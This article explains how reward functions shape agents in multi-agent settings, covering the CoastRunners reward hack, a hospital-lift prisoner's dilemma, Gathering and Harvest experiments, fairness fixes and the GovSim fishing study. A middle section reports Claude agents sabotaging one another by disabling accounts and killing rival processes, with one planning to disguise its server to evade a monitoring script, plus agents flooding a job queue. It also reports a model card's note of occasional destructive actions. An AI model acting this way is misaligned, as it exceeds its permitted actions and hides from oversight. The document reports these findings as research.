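# Unintended incentives from reward functions in multi-agent environments, and the risk when people depend on robots

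## What reward functions do when several agents share a world

In a multi-agent environment, several agents act at the same time and affect one another's results. An agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot that shares aisles with others or one of many trading programs in an electronic market. Engineers often steer agents with a reward function, a rule that gives an agent a numerical score for what happens and sets the target for its training or planning. A reward function that works well for one agent can lead several agents to behave in ways no designer wanted. This matters most where people have come to rely on the agents, as a hospital ward might rely on the robot that brings its medicines.

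Much of the research concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes this as a loop. The agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, the environment changes and gives the agent a single number, the reward, and the loop starts again. Over many rounds of trial and error, the algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. It searches for the policy with the largest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards given somewhat less weight. Designers therefore specify only the reward, and the agent's behaviour is whatever the algorithm finds that earns a high return.

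### One agent and a faulty score

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a 2016 OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known failure of this kind. Their team trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

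The points were a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of the outcome they want. Proxies are hard to avoid because, as the post concedes, it is often infeasible to capture exactly what an agent should do. But the design of the course was also part of the problem. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) think the boat probably would not have circled forever on a course with no lagoon or with slightly different targets. They conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without looking at the whole environment.

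That conclusion becomes awkward when a second agent arrives, because each agent is then part of the other's environment.

### When the surroundings also learn

When other agents follow fixed policies, an agent can treat them as part of its environment, as *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, and so faces an ordinary single-agent problem. For example, a robot that shares a corridor with a trolley on a strict timetable has a fixed best behaviour that training can look for. If the trolley also learns, its policy changes with its experience, and the behaviour that earns the robot the most reward changes too.

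Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compares Markov decision processes with Markov games. A Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent's problem, always has at least one optimal policy, which no other policy can beat from any state. A Markov game extends this model to several agents, so the next state and every agent's reward can depend on what all of them do. Many Markov games have no policy that is best against every opponent.

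In Littman's own experiment, a policy's success depended heavily on its opponent, even though the rewards for goals stayed the same. He simulated a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid, with one point per goal, and used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a player against an opponent that moved at random. The resulting policy won 99.4 percent of its games against the random opponent, 26.1 percent against a simple hand-written policy, and none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. Littman attributed this failure largely to Q-learning's search for deterministic policies, because every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

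The two sides in soccer are purely opposed, so it is unsurprising when one spoils the other's good plan. Designers face a harder case when two agents could both do well.

### Two robots and one lift

Suppose two delivery robots carry medicines around a hospital and share one lift. Each robot's reward function scores its own trips and gives more points for prompt arrival. At the lift, a robot can take turns or push in. The table gives hypothetical results for one shift.

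| | Robot B takes turns | Robot B pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A takes turns** | A earns 6, B earns 6; 10 medicines on time | A earns 3, B earns 8; 8 medicines on time |
| **Robot A pushes in** | A earns 8, B earns 3; 8 medicines on time | A earns 4, B earns 4; 5 medicines on time |

A best response is the action or policy that earns an agent the most while the others' behaviour stays fixed. In symbols, if $U_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other agents, the best responses of agent $i$ are

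$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

If robot B takes turns, robot A earns 6 by taking turns and 8 by pushing in. If B pushes in, A earns 3 by taking turns and 4 by pushing in. Pushing in is also better when A is uncertain about B. If B pushes in with probability $q$, A earns an average of $6 - 3q$ by taking turns and $8 - 4q$ by pushing in. The difference is $2 - q$, which is always at least 1. So pushing in is A's best response whatever B does, and since the table is symmetric, the same is true for B.

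A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing only its own. The lift example has exactly one equilibrium, in which both robots push in. Each robot then receives a reward of 4 instead of a possible 6, and 5 medicines arrive on time instead of a possible 10.

Neither reward function has a bug. Alone in the building, each robot would deliver promptly, which is what its reward function scores. The sum of the two rewards is also a decent guide to what the hospital wants. It is 12 when both robots take turns, 11 when one pushes in and 8 when both do, the same order as the 10, 8 and 5 medicines. A single controller that chose for both robots and maximised the total would have them take turns, but neither robot is trained on the total. This differs from the boat race, where the score itself ranked circling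 above finishing.

A single controller could choose every agent's actions, which Albrecht and colleagues call central learning, but the number of action combinations multiplies with each added agent. In a simulated foraging task with two agents, each independent learner had 6 actions to explore in every state, while a central learner had 36 combinations. Both methods ended at the optimal behaviour, but the independent learners solved the task faster. With five such agents, a central learner would have 7,776 combinations. Designers therefore have sound reasons to train agents separately, although doing so may lead to problems like the one in the lift example.

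The training record can also mislead people who watch only the rewards. Suppose both robots take turns at first. When A starts pushing in, its reward rises from 6 to 8, which looks like progress on its learning curve, but the number of medicines delivered on time falls from 10 to 8. Once B has adapted, each robot's reward is a third lower than at the start, while half as many medicines arrive on time, so the fall in reward understates the damage.

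A better learning algorithm does not solve the problem by itself. Albrecht and colleagues report that learning agents have been proved to converge only in restricted kinds of game. One proof covers games with two agents and two actions each, where a particular algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium. The lift is such a game, so under that algorithm both robots are guaranteed to end up pushing in.

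### The lift as a social dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse when all act so. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a precise test for games with two players and two actions, one cooperative and one selfish. Three conditions must all hold:

- Mutual cooperation earns more than mutual selfishness. At the lift, 6 exceeds 4.
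- Mutual cooperation earns more than cooperating with a selfish partner, and 6 exceeds 3.
- Mutual cooperation earns more than an even mix of exploiting and being the one exploited. Two sixes make 12, while 8 and 3 make 11.

The agents must also face at least one of two temptations, called "greed" and "fear". Greed means that an agent earns more by exploiting a cooperative partner than by cooperating with it (8 against 6). Fear means that an agent earns more when both are selfish than when it is exploited (4 against 3). Both terms describe only payoffs, so a robot needs no feelings for them to apply. The lift has both temptations, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma, the most studied game of this type.

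A single incentive to push in can be enough to cause trouble. If the hospital changes the lift's software so that pushing past a robot that takes turns earns 5.5 instead of 8, greed is gone, and taking turns becomes the best response to taking turns. But pushing in is still the best response to pushing in, because 4 exceeds 3. The lift now has a good equilibrium, a bad one, and a third in which the robots choose at random with fixed odds. Early in training, when both robots act more or less at random, taking turns earns an average of 4.5 and pushing in earns 4.75. That small difference can lead the robots to push in more often, and as one does so, taking turns becomes less rewarding for the other. Albrecht and colleagues describe independent learners reaching the worse equilibrium this way in the stag hunt, a game with the same structure.

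A fair objection is that the table covers only one shift, while the robots meet repeatedly. Suppose B takes turns until A pushes in, after which B always pushes in. A gains 2 once by pushing in, then loses 2 in every later shift. If A's training weights each shift by a factor $\gamma$ relative to the shift before, the later losses add up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which at least equals the gain when $\gamma$ is one half or more. Taking turns can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game, even with the original payoffs.

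Learning agents may not find that equilibrium. Dharna and colleagues describe 2018 simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents that learned independently kept choosing the selfish action. Agents using an algorithm called LOLA, which takes into account how an agent's actions will change its opponent's next learning step, arrived at tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates first and turns selfish only if the other player does. Because the agents learned differently in the same game, a designer who knows both reward functions still can't predict the outcome from them alone.

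### Failure without malice

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as a case where the actions of one or more other agents lead an agent that can do well in some circumstances to behave in a way that damages its own outcome. The definition applies with or without malice. The lift example fits reasonably well, because both robots could earn 6 but each ends with 4 as a result of the other's policy. Manheim classes clashes between agents with compatible goals as coordination failures, and in one of his models agents waste funds outbidding one another for a resource.

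He also cites a deployed system in which two pricing programs on Amazon, each following a simple fixed formula, drove the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars. If each program sets its price at a constant multiple of the other's, and the product of the two multiples is greater than one, the price grows with every round of updates. These programs did not learn and had no reward function, so the case is not evidence about training, but it shows that two harmless rules can together produce an absurd result that nobody intended.

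The definition's scope depends on what counts as an agent's "outcome". If it means reward, two robots that both get more reward by skipping a distant ward have not failed, however long the patients there wait. Manheim's models separate the metric an agent optimises from the goal behind it, and skipping the ward counts as a failure when measured against that goal. Defining outcomes by the goal is more useful for people who depend on the robots.

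### Where the mistake can lie

Behind such failures there can be quite different mistakes, and it helps to separate them because they call for different repairs.

When A pushes past B, a robot that takes turns at the lift, A gains 2 and B loses 3, but A's reward doesn't include B's loss. If it did, pushing in would no longer raise A's score. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern among AI agents that act for different principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf an agent acts (game theorists model this as a delegation game). Each agent rationally pursues its own goals, and together they produce harm. This problem has long been familiar in human markets. According to the framework, the main novelty is that an AI agent's behaviour can cause such a failure without its principal having specified that behaviour or even being aware of it.

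An obvious repair is to give both robots the same score, the number of medicines that reach any ward on time. Taking turns is then the best response in every case, since 10 exceeds 8 and 8 exceeds 5. This reward is right for the group, but it may carry little information about what each robot contributed. Albrecht and colleagues describe three robots trying to collect an item. Two succeed together, the third contributes nothing, and all three receive a reward of 1, so training also reinforces the third robot's useless action. This may be tolerable with two robots at one lift, but with forty in a large hospital, one robot's conduct would be hard to discern from the shared score.

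Even when the rewards are sensible, a rule of the environment can also permit a strategy that nobody foresaw. Dharna and colleagues retell a case from a simulated game of hide-and-seek whose first version had no outer boundary. The hiders, who had a head start, learned to grab a movable wall and run away behind it forever. Suppose the hospital lift gives priority to any robot with a low battery, which is a reasonable rule when only one robot uses the lift. With two robots, one could learn to arrive with its battery nearly empty, and the other would then gain by doing the same.

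Dharna and colleagues point out that a faulty reward is hard to separate from a faulty rule, because rewards and rules together specify the task. The hide-and-seek researchers changed both when they walled in the play area and added a penalty for leaving it. Similarly, the hospital could address its battery problem by either dropping the priority rule or taking points from a robot that lets its charge run down.

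## Racing for a resource that only one agent can use

The hospital lift carries one robot at a time. When a robot pushes in, it changes who rides first, but the lift makes no more trips. Charging points, loading bays, narrow doorways and slots on a busy computer have the same limit. The group gets a fixed amount of use out of such a resource, so any effort that agents put into reaching it first, or into holding a rival back, reduces the group's overall benefit.

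### How a race eats up its prize

Suppose two robots want the same charging point, and using it is worth 8 points to whichever gets it. Each can put effort into winning, for instance by waiting next to the charger when it could be working. Call the efforts $c_A$ and $c_B$, measured in points, and let each robot's chance of winning equal its share of the total effort. Robot A then expects

$$8\,\frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B} - c_A.$$

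If the robots made no effort and tossed a coin, each would expect 4 points. This isn't stable, because a robot that spends even 0.01 points always beats one that spends nothing. Robot A gains from more effort as long as each extra point spent adds more than one point to its expected prize, which stops when $8c_B/(c_A+c_B)^2 = 1$. This condition holds for both robots when each spends 2 points. Each still wins half the time, but now expects 2 points instead of 4.

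With $n$ robots and a prize worth $V$, the same steps give an effort of $V(n-1)/n^2$ per robot and $V(n-1)/n$ in total. If ten robots race for the 8-point charger, each puts in only 0.72 points of effort, which looks harmless on any one robot's record, but their combined effort offsets 7.2 of the charger's 8 points.

Only part of the effort of racing is wasted if it also does some other good. For example, a robot that drives faster to reach the lift first may also deliver its medicines sooner.

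Manheim uses the same share rule in a model he calls unintended resource contention. Each agent divides a limited budget between bidding for a fixed resource and using the share it gets. Bidding only redistributes the resource, while using it can benefit everyone. Manheim gives the example of research funding, where the hours scientists spend seeking grants reduce their time for research, sometimes causing a net loss.

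In another version of the model, all the agents have identical reward functions, and they still overspend on capturing the resource. Suppose two agents have 10 units each. If both bid 4, they split the resource evenly and have 12 units left between them to exploit it. If both bid 0.1, they still split it evenly but have 19.8 units left. An agent that knew its rival was equally capable and wanted the same thing would have no reason to bid high, so this waste is not a best response, unlike pushing in at the lift. It seems to depend on Manheim's assumption that the agents optimise without coordinating and without knowing about one another beforehand. Such an agent can learn that higher bids win more of the resource, but it doesn't know that the loser would have used the resource just as well.

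### Apples and a beam

These models have competition built into their equations. Leibo and colleagues tested whether fighting would emerge from learning, using a simulated game called Gathering. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. An apple vanishes when an agent takes it and reappears after a set number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam in a straight line, and an agent that is hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. A hit earns neither agent any points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

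Each agent learned independently with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each available action will bring. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The researchers varied how quickly apples came back and how long a removed agent stayed out, and trained agents for 40 million steps under each setting. They then measured aggression by how often agents fired while both were in play.

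A rough calculation suggests why both settings should matter. Suppose apples appear at rate $\lambda$ per step and one agent working alone can collect at most $m$ per step. While both agents are active, each collects the smaller of $\lambda/2$ and $m$ per step. Suppose also that the shooter loses $k$ steps of collecting when it attacks, and that the attack keeps the rival out for $N$ steps.

- If apples are scarce enough for one agent to take them all ($\lambda \le m$), removing the rival doubles the shooter's income. The attack pays whenever $N$ is larger than $k$.
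- If $\lambda = 1.5m$, removing the rival raises the shooter's income by only a third, from $0.75m$ to $m$. The attack pays only when $N$ is more than three times $k$.
- If apples are plentiful ($\lambda \ge 2m$), the shooter was already collecting as fast as it could. No length of removal makes the attack worthwhile.

This leaves out return fire and the distance between apples, but the experiment gave much the same result. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less so where apples were plentiful or removal was short. The differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further learning changed how often agents fired, they nearly always fired more.

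To see what sort of dilemma the agents were in, the researchers paired peaceful policies from the easy settings and aggressive ones from the harsh settings in every combination, and recorded the rewards in a table like the one for the lift. Most of the tables that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove the other agent and take every apple. Fear came from the risk of being the only peaceful agent. Two aggressive agents tend to knock each other out alternately, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

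The agents' design also affected how often they fired. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards fired more, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only afterwards. Agents with a larger store of past experience fired less, because practice helped them dodge the beam more than it helped them aim. Agents with larger neural networks fired more, and the researchers' explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so it takes a larger network. Upgrading the learner could therefore lead to fighting that the same reward function had not produced before.

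More capable agents do not always fight more. Leibo and colleagues ran a companion game, Wolfpack, in which two hunters earn more reward if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in this game, because joint hunting was the harder skill to learn. This suggests that extra capacity helps agents learn whichever profitable behaviour is more difficult, though this evidence compares only two network sizes.

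### The same game with programs that a language model wrote

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) returned to Gathering, using large language models instead of trial-and-error training. A model wrote a short program to choose an agent's actions, and ten copies of the program played the game together. The model then used the results to write an improved version, and this step was repeated for a total of three improvements. Gallego used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some runs the model was given only the average reward per agent. In others it was also given four social measures, which covered the total harvest, how equally the agents shared it, whether apples remained available late in the game, and how few agents the beam had knocked out. In both cases the model was instructed to maximise the reward per agent.

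One program from the reward-only runs gave each agent a vertical strip of the grid and added several layers of combat rules. An agent fired whenever a shot would remove a rival, chased any wounded rival within eight squares, and fled when it was one hit from removal. With the social measures, a model wrote a program whose agents never fired. It assigned every square to the agent that could reach it soonest and redrew the boundaries as agents moved.

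The scores barely reflected this. Gemini's programs collected 4.58 apples per step across all ten agents with reward-only feedback and 4.59 with the social measures. Claude's averages were 3.47 and 3.53, but its results with the social measures ranged from 1.60 to 4.58, so the gap between the averages means little. Part of the reason may be that Gemini's programs were close to the maximum with both kinds of feedback. The map had about 120 places for apples, each refilling after 25 steps, which allows at most roughly 4.8 apples per step. A designer who looked only at the total could easily have missed the combat rules.

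All ten agents ran the same program, which limits what we can learn about incentives from these results. The model was in effect maximising the group's average, so shooting could not benefit one agent while lowering the score. The combat rules look more like Manheim's second case, where agents with a common goal waste effort on capture, than like the temptation that Leibo and colleagues found. The rules also came partly from the prompt, which described the beam and listed a ready-made function for "exploitative" actions. The peaceful program never faced an outsider, and a single agent that fires might do very well among nine that don't.

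### Hiding the prize

An agent can also hold its rivals back by keeping them uninformed. In *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller (2009) studied robots that foraged in an arena with a food source and could emit a blue light visible to other robots' cameras. An evolutionary procedure favoured the controllers of the robots that fed best. Over the first few generations, the robots became good at finding food while emitting light more or less at random. Because they gathered at the food, the light was strongest there, and other robots could use it to find the food faster.

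The robots were competing for the food, so a robot that lit up next to it attracted rivals. Later generations emitted much less light there, but they never went completely dark. As the light became a poorer guide to the food, emitting it harmed a robot less, and the pressure to suppress it faded. The population settled at a low level of information, with a lot of variation between robots.

Nobody had asked for secrecy. In a hospital, a robot might similarly report a free charging point late, or not at all, because prompt reports tend to bring other robots to that point. This interference would be harder to spot than a beam because the evidence is a missing message.

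### Three instructions and one server

Agents can also end up racing each other because their principals gave them instructions that cannot all succeed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this, prompted by behaviour the company had seen in deployment. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. The server could run only one version, and at the start no agent knew about the others. The researchers watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

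With every model tested, the agents soon treated the interference as deliberate and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 also planned to conceal its own version by having it identify itself as a rival's, so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it running.

The outcome of the conflicts depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents left messages explaining their conflicting instructions, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to decide. Asking a human was arguably the only correct outcome, because the agents could not work out among themselves which language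 their principals wanted.

The 98 percent needs careful interpretation because in some of the Mythos runs an agent won by force and only then undid the damage, which might be too late on a hospital's live server. Anthropic also found that more capable models were not consistently more ready to settle, and that they could take forceful action faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 similarly reports that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing goals that users assign, somewhat more often than the earlier Opus 4.8.

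These agents were given a task but no reward function while they worked. The sabotage came from their instructions together with behavior learned in earlier training, and the experiment does not separate their effects. It does show that a model can start such a conflict even when no designer has rewarded it for winning one.

### Making the resource less scarce

The Gathering results suggest a fix that doesn't require changing the reward function. When there are enough apples for everyone, an agent gains nothing by attacking. A hospital could likewise install a second lift, or spread deliveries over the day so that two robots seldom need the lift at once.

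Making a resource abundant is expensive, and whether it stays abundant depends on the number of agents. A lift with room to spare for two robots may not have enough for six, and a hospital that is pleased with its first two robots is likely to buy more.

### Charging for pushing in

The most direct change to the rewards is a penalty of $p$ points for pushing in. At the lift, a robot facing one that takes turns then earns $8-p$ by pushing in and 6 by taking turns. Against a robot that pushes in, it earns $4-p$ by pushing in and 3 by taking turns. Taking turns therefore earns more against a robot that takes turns if $p$ is greater than 2, and against a robot that pushes in if $p$ is greater than 1.

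| Penalty $p$ | Best response to a robot that takes turns | Best response to a robot that pushes in | Stable result | Medicines on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Push in | Push in | Both push in | 5 |
| Between 1 and 2 | Push in | Take turns | One pushes in and the other gives way | 8 |
| Above 2 | Take turns | Take turns | Both take turns | 10 |

A penalty below 1 lowers both robots' scores and changes nothing else. An engineer who tries 0.5, sees no effect and concludes that penalties don't work would be giving up too early.

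The middle range is more deceptive. Deliveries improve from 5 to 8, and the robots stop clashing at the door, so the repair looks like a success. But the same robot gives way every time. If each robot serves its own ward, one ward always gets its medicines late, and chance events early in training may decide which. With $p = 1.5$ the robot that pushes in earns 6.5 and the other earns 3, and neither can do better by changing its own policy. (There is also an equilibrium in which each robot pushes in at random with probability $2-p$. At $p=1.5$ that delivers 7.75 medicines on time on average, slightly fewer, though the lateness no longer falls on one ward.)

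A penalty above 2 works if the system detects every offence. If it detects only half of them, a robot that pushes in loses half the penalty on average, so the hospital has to set the penalty above 4. Large penalties cause another problem when the detector makes mistakes, because a robot that loses points when a trolley shoves it through the door may learn to avoid the lift.

The right penalty also depends on demand. Suppose that on busy days pushing in against a robot that takes turns earns 10 instead of 8, with the other payoffs unchanged. A penalty of 2.5 is enough on a normal day, but on a busy day pushing in still earns 7.5 after the penalty, more than the 6 from taking turns, and the hospital is back in the middle row of the table. Engineers who tune the penalty in a quiet week would discover the problem only when the hospital is busy, which is the worst time for it to occur.

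### An allocator that weighs fairness

Instead of charging robots for taking the lift, the hospital could have a central program assign it. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *DECAF*, train agents for this arrangement. Each agent estimates how valuable each of its possible actions would be, and the allocator chooses the combination with the highest total that the available resources permit. To stop the same agents winning every time, the training aims for

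$$\max\; (1-\beta)\,U + \beta F,$$

where $U$ is the agents' total reward and $F$ measures fairness. In the main experiments $F$ is minus the variance of the rewards that the agents have accumulated, so it is highest when all have received the same. The weight $\beta$ runs from 0, where only the total counts, to 1, where only fairness does. One variant learns separate estimates for the two parts, which lets an operator change $\beta$ after training without starting again.

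One of Kumar and Yeoh's simulations is close to the lift problem. Agents compete for a single job that rewards whoever holds it, and another agent can take it only after the holder leaves. Under FEN, an earlier fairness method that they adapted for comparison, the agents earned 99.89 in total and the worst-off agent got nothing. A DECAF variant that adds a fairness estimate to an existing measure of usefulness earned 96 in total, and its worst-off agent got 22.71. Sharing the job reduced the total by about 4 percent, which seems worthwhile.

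The loss in total reward was larger when agents also had to move across a grid to reach the job. The same variant's total dropped to 61.68, against 94.88 for FEN, although the variant with separately learned estimates still reached 88.63. The grid test also showed that fairness scores can mislead when read without the total reward. In one configuration, SOTO, another earlier method, had a variance of exactly zero because no agent earned anything.

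An allocator needs authority over every agent, which is plausible for one hospital's own robots but much less so where two companies' robots share a building. It also depends on the agents' estimates of their own needs. Kumar and Yeoh train those estimates within one system, but a company that wanted its robot served first would have a reason to inflate them. The hospital cares about patients, but $F$ compares robots, so equal rewards could be quite unfair if one robot serves an intensive care ward and the other carries linen.

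### Rewards that shrink with success

In *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018) propose a fix that needs no allocator and no information about other agents. Each agent keeps a running total of its recent reward, and the higher that total, the less the next reward counts in training, so an agent that has just done well has little reason to rush for more. In the simplest version, which they recommend, rewards count in full until the recent total passes a threshold and then count for nothing.

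The researchers tested diminishing rewards in a version of Gathering on a five-by-five grid, with no beam. One agent could move two squares per turn and the other only one, so the faster agent would normally take most of the apples. With diminishing rewards, the slower agent got noticeably more than it otherwise would. The faster agent still collected more than the slower one, as the researchers wanted, because they saw no merit in forcing equal shares on agents of unequal ability.

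However, the shrinking rewards led the faster agent to leave apples for the other when apples returned quickly, but made no significant difference when they returned at a quarter of that rate. This is probably because an agent that rarely finds an apple rarely reaches the threshold, so its apples still earn the full reward. Leibo and colleagues saw the most aggression when apples were scarce, so the method is weakest where a designer would most want it. Sun and colleagues presented this limit as a design feature, arguing that an agent should hold back only once it has enough.

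Another drawback is that the total collected tends to fall, because apples reappear only after an agent takes them, and an agent that has had enough stops taking them. This hardly matters in a simulation, but people would find it harder to accept a delivery robot that slows down because it has already received plenty of reward that morning.

### Taking turns by rule

The hospital could also have the lift's own controller admit the robots alternately. The robots could then no longer push in, even if they were rewarded for it. On the lift's payoffs, this gives the best result in the table, 10 medicines on time, whatever the robots have learned.

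Strict alternation leaves the lift idle when the robot whose turn it is doesn't need it, and everything stops if that robot breaks down in the doorway. Alternation also treats routine and urgent deliveries alike. The controller could skip absent robots and let urgent loads go first, but then a robot gains by arriving early to hold a place or by marking its load as urgent. Manheim makes the general point that agents can also exploit coordination mechanisms.

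Serving requests in order of arrival has a similar problem, because agents can race to make the request. Anthropic saw an extreme case when it asked language-model agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that asked for a place 30 times per second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about 20,500 requests per job. A cap on requests per agent would stop this flood of requests, but it would also reward an owner for running more agents.

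## Overusing a resource that all agents share

Some shared resources get worse as agents use them, unlike a charging point, which works as well after use as before. Every catch from a lake leaves fewer fish to breed, and every robot in a busy corridor slows the ones behind it. An agent that uses such a resource gets all of the benefit but only part of the harm, so a group of agents can run the resource down even if none of them pushes in or attacks a rival.

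Overuse can deplete a shared resource or congest it. A depleted resource regrows from whatever is left, so heavy use now reduces the supply later. Under congestion, each user makes the resource slower or more expensive for everyone else using it at the time, even though nothing runs out.

### The last apples in a patch

Researchers often study depletion in Harvest, a simulated apple-picking game much like Gathering. Apples in Gathering came back after a fixed delay, but in Harvest the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many others remain nearby. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) set the chance of regrowth in an empty place at 1 percent per step when one or two apples were within two squares of it, 5 percent with three or four, and 10 percent with five or more. With none, no apple could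 grow back there.

Once agents have stripped an area, it stays bare until the episode ends. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) and *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) kept this rule but made the resource grow more slowly.

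McKee and colleagues also grouped the apples into separate patches, which simplifies the arithmetic. An empty place refills with probability 0.001 per step when one apple remains in its patch, 0.005 when two remain, and 0.025 when three or more remain. The table applies this rule to a patch with ten places, assuming agents keep the number of apples constant.

| Apples left standing | Empty places | New apples per 1,000 steps |
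|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 40 |
| 3 | 7 | 175 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 |
| 9 | 1 | 25 |

An agent alone with this patch would do best to pick seven apples and then take each new one as it appears. That brings in about 180 apples over a 1,000-step episode, while picking everything at once brings in 10.

Now suppose that six agents share the patch equally and have picked it down to three apples. If one of them takes another, the patch needs 25 steps on average to get back to three. In that time the group would otherwise have collected about 4.4 apples. A lone agent would be giving up 4.4 apples to get one. An agent in the group of six also gets one, but its share of the loss is only about 0.7, so the extra pick pays. The same is true for each of the other five. (With four agents the share would be 1.1, and the pick would no longer pay.)

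This assumes that the other agents wait while the patch recovers. If they don't, restraint is worth even less, because another agent eats whatever the restrained agent leaves. McKee and colleagues describe this problem for the last apple in a patch. Eating it earns a guaranteed point, but saving it helps only if every other agent also holds back.

### Skilled harvesters and an empty field

Perolat and colleagues trained independent agents on Harvest with deep Q-networks, the method Leibo and colleagues had used for Gathering. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. Groups improved less steadily. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered about, picked the apples they came across, and left plenty unpicked. Then they became good at finding apples, and at the low point of training they emptied the map about halfway through each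 episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

The recovery began after about 1,500 episodes and came from agents attacking each other with a beam that removed its target for 25 steps. As they fired more often, fewer of them were harvesting at any moment, so the apples had time to regrow and the group's total rose slightly above its starting level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

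In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It drove the others out of one part of the map and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven stripped most of the rest. This makes sense because an agent that will eat all the regrown apples itself has good reason to leave some unpicked. But territories made the group less equal. On maps whose regions had walls and a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the reward for a long time. On a map with one especially productive region, the others never caught up.

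The agents were small neural networks in a simple simulation, and the field has advanced a lot since 2017. But the observation that agents can become steadily more skilled while their own returns fall has held up.

### A lake shared by language models

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave large language models a similar problem in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch, the simulation makes the catches public, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute, use the same arithmetic.

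Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave double to 100. The table shows the stock at the start of each month under that rule and under two others that let each agent take slightly more.

| Month | Each takes 10 | One takes 12, the others 10 | Each takes 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 96 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 88 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 72 | Empty |
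| 5 | 100 | 40 | Empty |
| 6 | 100 | Empty | Empty |

If all the agents show restraint, each catches 120 tons of fish over a year. If each takes 12 tons a month, each gets only 32 tons before the fish are gone. If just one agent takes 2 tons too many each month, the lake is empty in the fifth month, because every ton missing from the stock becomes two missing tons a month later.

Taking more can still be the best choice for each agent individually. An extra ton is worth 1 to the agent that catches it, but it leaves 2 tons fewer next month. If the five agents then divide the lake evenly, that agent loses only 0.4. By this calculation, all five should catch as much as they can in the first month, and each ends up with 20 tons.

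Whether an agent benefits from saving fish depends on what the agents expect. If they know which month is the last, they will empty the lake that month, so a ton saved for it returns only 0.4 to the agent that saved it. The agents therefore empty the lake a month earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, so they empty it in the first. If nobody knows when the fishing ends, and the agents would respond to one greedy catch by emptying the lake, restraint can be an equilibrium, as taking turns was in the repeated lift game.

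Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each scenario, and counted the runs in which the resource lasted all twelve months. It did so in 53.3 percent of runs with GPT-4o, 46.7 percent with Claude 3 Opus, 40 percent with GPT-4-turbo, 20 percent with Qwen-110B and 6.7 percent with GPT-4. It never did with eight other models, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet. The top three had eight, seven and six successes, so their order means little. Groups of Llama-3-70B agents always exhausted the resource in the first month and averaged 20 units each, exactly as calculated for greedy agents.

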